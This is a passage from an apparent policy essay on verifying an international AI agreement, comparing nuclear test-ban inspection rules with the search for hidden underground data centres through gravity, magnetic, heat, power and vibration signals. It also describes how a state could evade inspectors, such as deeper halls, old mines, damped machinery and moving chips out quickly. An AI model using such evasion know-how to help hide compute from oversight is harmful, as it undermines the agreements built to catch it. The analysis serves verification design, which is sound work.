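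Once inspectors are close, a data hall should be easier to detect than an explosion cavity. Suppose a hall is 100 metres long, 50 metres wide and 10 metres high, and its centre is 100 metres deep in the same rock as the reference cavity. Its volume is 50,000 cubic metres, so 125,000 tonnes of rock are missing. The formula used for the cavity gives a reduction in gravity of 83 microgals directly above the hall, about 15 times as much as for the reference cavity. (The formula treats the missing rock as a single point. Spreading it over the length and width of the hall lowers the figure to about 73.)

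Such a hall could hold 10,000 H100 chips, with half a square metre of floor per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, estimates that a facility with that capacity would consume about 10 megawatts. The next table compares the two targets. The figures for the hall were calculated for this example, not measured.

| | Reference cavity | Data hall |
|---|---|---|
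| Volume | 7,240 m³ | 50,000 m³ |
| Depth of the centre | 150 m | 100 m |
| Reduction in gravity directly above | 5.4 microgals | 83 microgals |
| Share of the area needed for a full seismic reflection at 50 hertz | 2% | 40% |
| Time when it began | Known from seismic waves | Usually unknown |
| Change over time | Aftershocks and radioactive gases fade | Heat and vibration continue while it runs |
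| Decisive evidence | Radioactive sample from the melt | AI chips inside the hall |

The hall's flat roof would also reflect seismic waves better than the curved wall of a cavity. Because workers would carry the excavated rock away, no shell of displaced rock could cancel the reduction in gravity. Removing the rock would take about 5,000 lorry loads of 25 tonnes each, so satellite images might show the traffic or the spoil heap.

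The steel in the racks, transformers and reinforced concrete would add a magnetic signal. If there were 500 tonnes of it, with the same magnetic strength per tonne as the steel object in the earlier examples, the anomaly above the hall would be about 30 nanotesla. It could be much smaller, because the permanent magnetism of the separate pieces would partly cancel out.

An old mine would remove some of these advantages. Its tunnels reduce gravity whether or not anyone has installed computers in them, and a spoil heap there would attract no attention. Greater depth would also help to hide a new hall, since at 300 metres the same hall would reduce gravity by only 9 microgals.

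### Heat, power and vibration

A working data centre also gives off signals that an explosion cavity does not. *How to Catch a GPU* describes measuring physical signatures as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, but as especially helpful for underground facilities. Simple physics gives an idea of what inspectors could measure at the example hall.

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and rock conducts heat poorly. If the walls of the hall were 30 degrees warmer than the surrounding granite, the rock would carry away about 0.4 megawatts after a month of operation, and less after that. The operators would have to remove the other 9.6 megawatts with air or water. If they used only air and warmed it by 10 degrees, they would need to move about 800 cubic metres a second, enough to replace all the air in the hall every minute.

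A stream could carry the heat away less conspicuously. Ten megawatts would warm a flow of 1 cubic metre a second by 2.4 degrees. An infrared camera could help inspectors find a warm vent or outlet but would not reveal the hall itself, because heat takes decades to pass through 100 metres of rock.

Inspectors could also look for signs of the electricity supply. At 20,000 volts, a three-phase cable would carry about 290 amperes in each conductor. If the conductors were 10 centimetres apart, the cable's alternating magnetic field would be about 70 nanotesla at 10 metres and 8 nanotesla at 30 metres, although steel armour would weaken it. Inspectors would need a sensor for rapidly changing fields, because an ordinary survey magnetometer measures the steady field. If the operators used diesel generators instead, the generators would burn about 50 tonnes of fuel a day, or two lorry loads.

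Fans, pumps and transformers vibrate at steady frequencies. A motor turning 25 times a second shakes the ground at 25 hertz, and a transformer on a 50-hertz grid hums at 100 hertz. Inspectors under an AI agreement would look for these sharp peaks in the seismic spectrum, which are a nuisance to researchers looking for the resonance of a cavity. In the fairly absorbent rock of the earlier seismic example, absorption would leave 37% of the amplitude after 1 kilometre at 25 hertz, but only 2% at 100 hertz. Soft mounts under the machines would weaken the vibration at its source. The peaks would show only that machinery was running, since a factory or a mine pump can produce them too.

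Smaller facilities are much harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw power around the clock, and finds no distinctive power signature for data centres that use well under 10 megawatts. A cluster just above the draft's limit of 16 chips would use less than 20 kilowatts. Inspectors would be very unlikely to find it from outside without chip records or a witness.

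### How the test ban's rules would have to change

The next table shows how well the treaty's main rules fit this target. "Published" means a proposal already contains the idea, and "inference" means the idea is drawn only from the treaty's text and the comparison above.

| Test-ban rule | What an AI agreement would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rest on network data or national technical means | Witnesses and chip records count as evidence too, with some corroboration | Published; corroboration as a condition is an inference |
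| Closed list of techniques, very hard to amend | A list that names heat, power and vibration and that technical staff can update | Updating by staff is published; the signals are an inference |
| Least intrusive techniques first | Control of the exits and entry within a day, with ground surveys only if needed | Entry within a day is published; the order is an inference |
| 30 of 51 votes to start | Inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects | Inference, contrary to the published draft |
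| One area of up to 1,000 km² | Several small areas at once | Inference |
| Inspected state may have copies of all data | Copies only after inspectors have secured the site | Inference |
| Equipment list adopted after entry into force | List agreed and tested before entry into force | Joint vetting of devices is published; the timing is an inference |
| Large exercises before entry into force | The same, with a real data centre as the hidden target | Pilot programmes are published; the hidden target is an inference |
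| Restricted-access sites of up to 4 km² | Much smaller sites, or measurements of everything that crosses the boundary | Inference |

The test ban's rule on evidence would exclude some of the best information about a hidden data centre, such as testimony from a technician who installed the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft encourages such people to come forward, protects them from retaliation and obliges states to offer them asylum. But an informer can lie or work for a rival government. A fair compromise might be to require at least one piece of physical evidence that supports the witness, such as a shipment of chips or an unexplained power line.

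The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already works in a similar way. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the agency compares what states declare with its own inspection data and with other sources, such as news reports. She thinks researchers could soon build a public database for AI that includes shipments of computing hardware. She considers full inventories of data-centre hardware less feasible, because a central body would need the power to demand them. Without inventories, it would be difficult to show that chips are missing.

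To help avoid false suspicions, Part III of the test ban's Protocol also provides for states to give voluntary notice of any chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more. An AI agreement could include a similar provision for large underground works and new power connections above 10 megawatts. An honest state would then have an explanation on record before anyone asked, and if a state declared a false purpose, inspectors could check it.

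### Techniques and timing

Of the techniques in the closed list in paragraph 69, infrared imaging, magnetic and gravity mapping, and active seismic surveys would be useful for an AI agreement, but gamma-ray measurements and drilling for radioactive samples would not. The list allows passive seismic recording only for aftershocks, so inspectors would have no clear right to record the hum of a cooling system. It also omits power consumption. An AI agreement would therefore have to list measurements of heat in air and water, alternating magnetic fields, electricity and fuel use, and machine vibration.

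The inspection rules should also be easier to update, because computer hardware changes faster than geology. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body change inspection methods, subject to a veto by the Executive Council. This is more flexible than the test ban's amendment rule, though the United States or China could still block any technique it considered too effective against itself.

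The timetable would need the largest change. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100 chips could reach the banned 10^24 operations in 1.2 days, and 1,000 chips in 12 days. Under the test ban, up to nine days can pass between an inspection request and the first measurement, and inspectors might have to wait almost three more weeks before using most geophysical techniques.

Chips are also easy to move. Ten thousand of them fit into 1,250 servers. At about 130 kilograms each, the servers weigh around 160 tonnes in total, or eight lorry loads. A crew that knew an inspection was coming could probably empty the hall within days. Access within 24 hours would therefore achieve little without control of the exits. Exit controls would still leave a gap, because the draft allows searches only after the Council has called for the inspection, and the suspected state might learn of the request during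 the Council's debate.

The order of work should also change under an AI agreement, with inspectors securing the exits first and then going inside. The test ban keeps inspectors out of most buildings at first, and its exception for mine entrances would help them get into an underground hall but not a data centre in a warehouse. According to Scher and colleagues, anyone inside a large data centre can see at once what it is. Gravity and seismic surveys would be necessary only if inspectors couldn't find the entrance or suspected a further room behind a wall.

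### Votes, areas and data

The test ban's Council has four days to decide on an inspection request, and a data centre's operators could remove the evidence in that time. If an AI agreement needs inspectors on site within a day or two, the "red light" procedure from the test-ban talks would suit it better. Under that procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless enough members object. The share needed to block an inspection could be high, such as the three quarters in Iran's draft.

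The United States and China might both reject an AI agreement if they could not veto inspections of their own territory. The proposed limit of 20 inspections a year would make such inspections easier to accept, as would a penalty for frivolous requests, which the test ban has. If the two powers still insisted on a veto, the inspection rights would apply mainly to other countries. The United States and China would then have to rely on their own intelligence to check each other, which Scher and colleagues expect them to do anyway.

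The 1,000-square-kilometre limit on an inspection area reflects the uncertainty in locating a seismic event. Evidence about a data centre would often narrow the search to a much smaller area, but a state could divide its chips among several sites. If an AI agreement kept the test ban's rule that no state has to accept two inspections at once, the state could move chips from one site to the next. Several small areas would work better than one large one, provided inspectors could enter them all at the same time.

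Smaller areas would also make a ground search practical. If gravity stations were 200 metres apart, one would always be within 141 metres of the point above the example hall and register at least 16 microgals. An area of 10 square kilometres would need about 250 stations, which three crews could measure in just over two days. A blind search of 1,000 square kilometres would take a hundred times as long, which would not be justified even for this easier target.

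The inspected state's right to copies of the data would be riskier under an AI agreement than under the test ban, because chips can be moved and an explosion cavity cannot. A state that saw a gravity low appear over its underground hall could remove the chips that night. The inspectors could keep their measurements under joint seal until they had secured the exits, as the test ban already permits for some photographs. After that, they should share the data promptly. An innocent state may know that the low comes from an old mine, and the inspectors would waste days if they waited until the end of the inspection to ask.

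### Equipment and rehearsals

Governments would need to agree on the equipment list for an AI agreement before it entered into force, because chips could disappear while they argued about instruments. Devices that inspectors would bring into a data centre are harder to agree on, because they might also be used to copy a valuable model. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the monitoring devices used on chips, with some technical details published and others kept secret to make cheating harder. Thermometers, gravimeters and seismometers that stay outside the building should be much easier to agree on.

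The CTBTO rehearses inspections even though the treaty is not yet in force. An AI agreement could adopt this practice almost unchanged, and it would work better for AI because organisers could hide a real data centre, whereas no exercise can include a nuclear explosion. They could install working servers in a disused mine, keep the location from the inspectors and include several empty mines as decoys. Electric heaters and fans could stand in for the servers, imitating much of their heat, power use and vibration. The results would show how often inspectors found the right site and how often they chose a wrong one.

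Proposals for AI agreements already include some advance testing. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes followed by red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a verification system. Scher and colleagues propose a step-by-step path towards their treaty, in which the United States and China would test how to verify the use of chips before the full agreement takes effect. These trials could expose weaknesses in devices and procedures, but testing a search would still require an exercise with a hidden target.

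### A closed site around the whole hall

If negotiators copied the rule on restricted-access sites unchanged, it could keep inspectors away from the entire violation. The example hall covers 0.005 square kilometres, so a site of 4 square kilometres would be 800 times as large. If the hall were at the centre of a square site, the nearest boundary would be 1 kilometre away. At that distance, the hall would reduce gravity by 0.08 microgals, about a hundredth of the error in a single careful reading, and its magnetic signal would be at most a few hundredths of a nanotesla.

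The same site would protect a nuclear test less well, because aftershocks and escaping gas may be detectable from outside. A data hall produces neither, so inspectors at the boundary would need the right to measure what passes in and out. Vibration might reach them through the rock, and the hall's power, fuel and cooling water would have to cross the boundary unless the site had its own supplies. If 12 megawatts entered a military base and its officials could account for only 2, inspectors would have a strong reason to ask for entry, while having learned little about the base's other activities.

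Smaller sites would also help. In a square site 200 metres wide, the hall could be no more than 100 metres from the nearest boundary, where the reduction in gravity would be about 29 microgals. But such a site has only a hundredth of the area the test ban allows, and many military installations are larger. Governments would probably resist this limit more than they would resist meters on their power lines.

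If inspectors do get inside a data centre, an AI agreement would need to be careful about copying the test ban's other protections for the inspected state, such as the right to shroud sensitive equipment. Shrouds would rarely prevent inspectors from finding an explosion site, but in a data centre the covered equipment could be the evidence. A state might cover its racks and say that they contained ordinary computers for a secret military project. One solution would be to let a few inspectors open a random sample of racks and identify the type of chip, without connecting anything to the machines or seeing the data.

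A state could still refuse entry. Baker and colleagues point to a stronger response in nuclear non-proliferation than the test ban provides, which is that inspectors' governments could presume that a refusal indicates a violation. An agreement could also define refusal as a breach of procedure. This would make refusal less attractive to a guilty state, but it would also pressure an innocent state to expose a legitimate secret. It would be fair only if the state could first offer another way to settle the question.

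### Objections

Many governments would see inspectors as spies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the visits to protect such secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets.

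These replies are more convincing for declared data centres, where both sides can prepare the site and install agreed equipment. An inspection of an undeclared site may expose a military tunnel whose existence is secret, and no tool inside the data centre can undo that disclosure. Meters at the boundary, a narrow question and a yearly limit would reduce the harm. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. That would make legitimate data centres easier to inspect, but a state that wanted to hide a data centre would have good reason to ignore the advice.

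Operators could also switch off the computers or move them before inspectors arrived. Switching them off would stop the heat and vibration within hours or days, but the hall, its steel and the chips would remain, and the operators would lose computing time while the inspectors stayed. Moving the chips is a more serious problem, because an empty hall with large cables and cooling pipes is suspicious but does not prove a violation.

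Controls at declared data centres would make it harder for a state to hide chips in them after emptying a secret hall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests jointly monitoring the gates through which chips enter and leave declared facilities, and says this could be feasible in less than two years. With such controls, the state would need another secret place for its chips. It might have one ready, which is another reason for inspecting several sites at once.

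Critics might add that states rarely use inspection rights that are politically risky to use. The test ban provides no evidence against this objection because it is not in force. States have made more use of routine inspections. The first START treaty, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, led to hundreds of them in its first few years, according to Scher and colleagues. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites its successor, New START, as a model for visits to declared data centres. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year.

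Regular visits would keep inspectors in practice and make a request for an unusual visit seem less like an accusation. But the START inspections covered known sites and agreed objects, so they are weak evidence that a government would open an undeclared tunnel to inspectors. The possibility of an inspection might still deter a violation, especially if the agreement did not let the suspected state block the inspection.

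The most persuasive criticism is that tracking chips and gathering intelligence would matter more than searching the ground. A state needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few manufacturers make, but it can put them in any of many buildings and mines. Scher and colleagues expect sales records to reveal most of the chips, even those in classified programmes. But they also estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. If this is even roughly right, records alone could miss enough chips to fill several halls like the one in the example.

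Scher and colleagues rate satellite images and power monitoring as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but satellite images as only somewhat useful at 1,000 chips and of no use at 100. They consider inspections very useful down to 100 chips, because other methods can only raise suspicions, which someone must then check by looking inside. This is compatible with Baker and colleagues' description of inspections as supplementary, since inspectors can resolve a suspicion that other methods had to raise first.

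The right to enter buildings and mines quickly is therefore more useful to an AI agreement than the right to survey the ground. Geophysical surveys would help in fewer cases, such as when a witness can name a valley but not an entrance, or when a mine seems to use far more power than its pumps and lifts need. Negotiators could include survey rights at modest cost, because the instruments already exist and a hidden computer hall would be a larger and shallower target than the one the CTBTO has been preparing to find.
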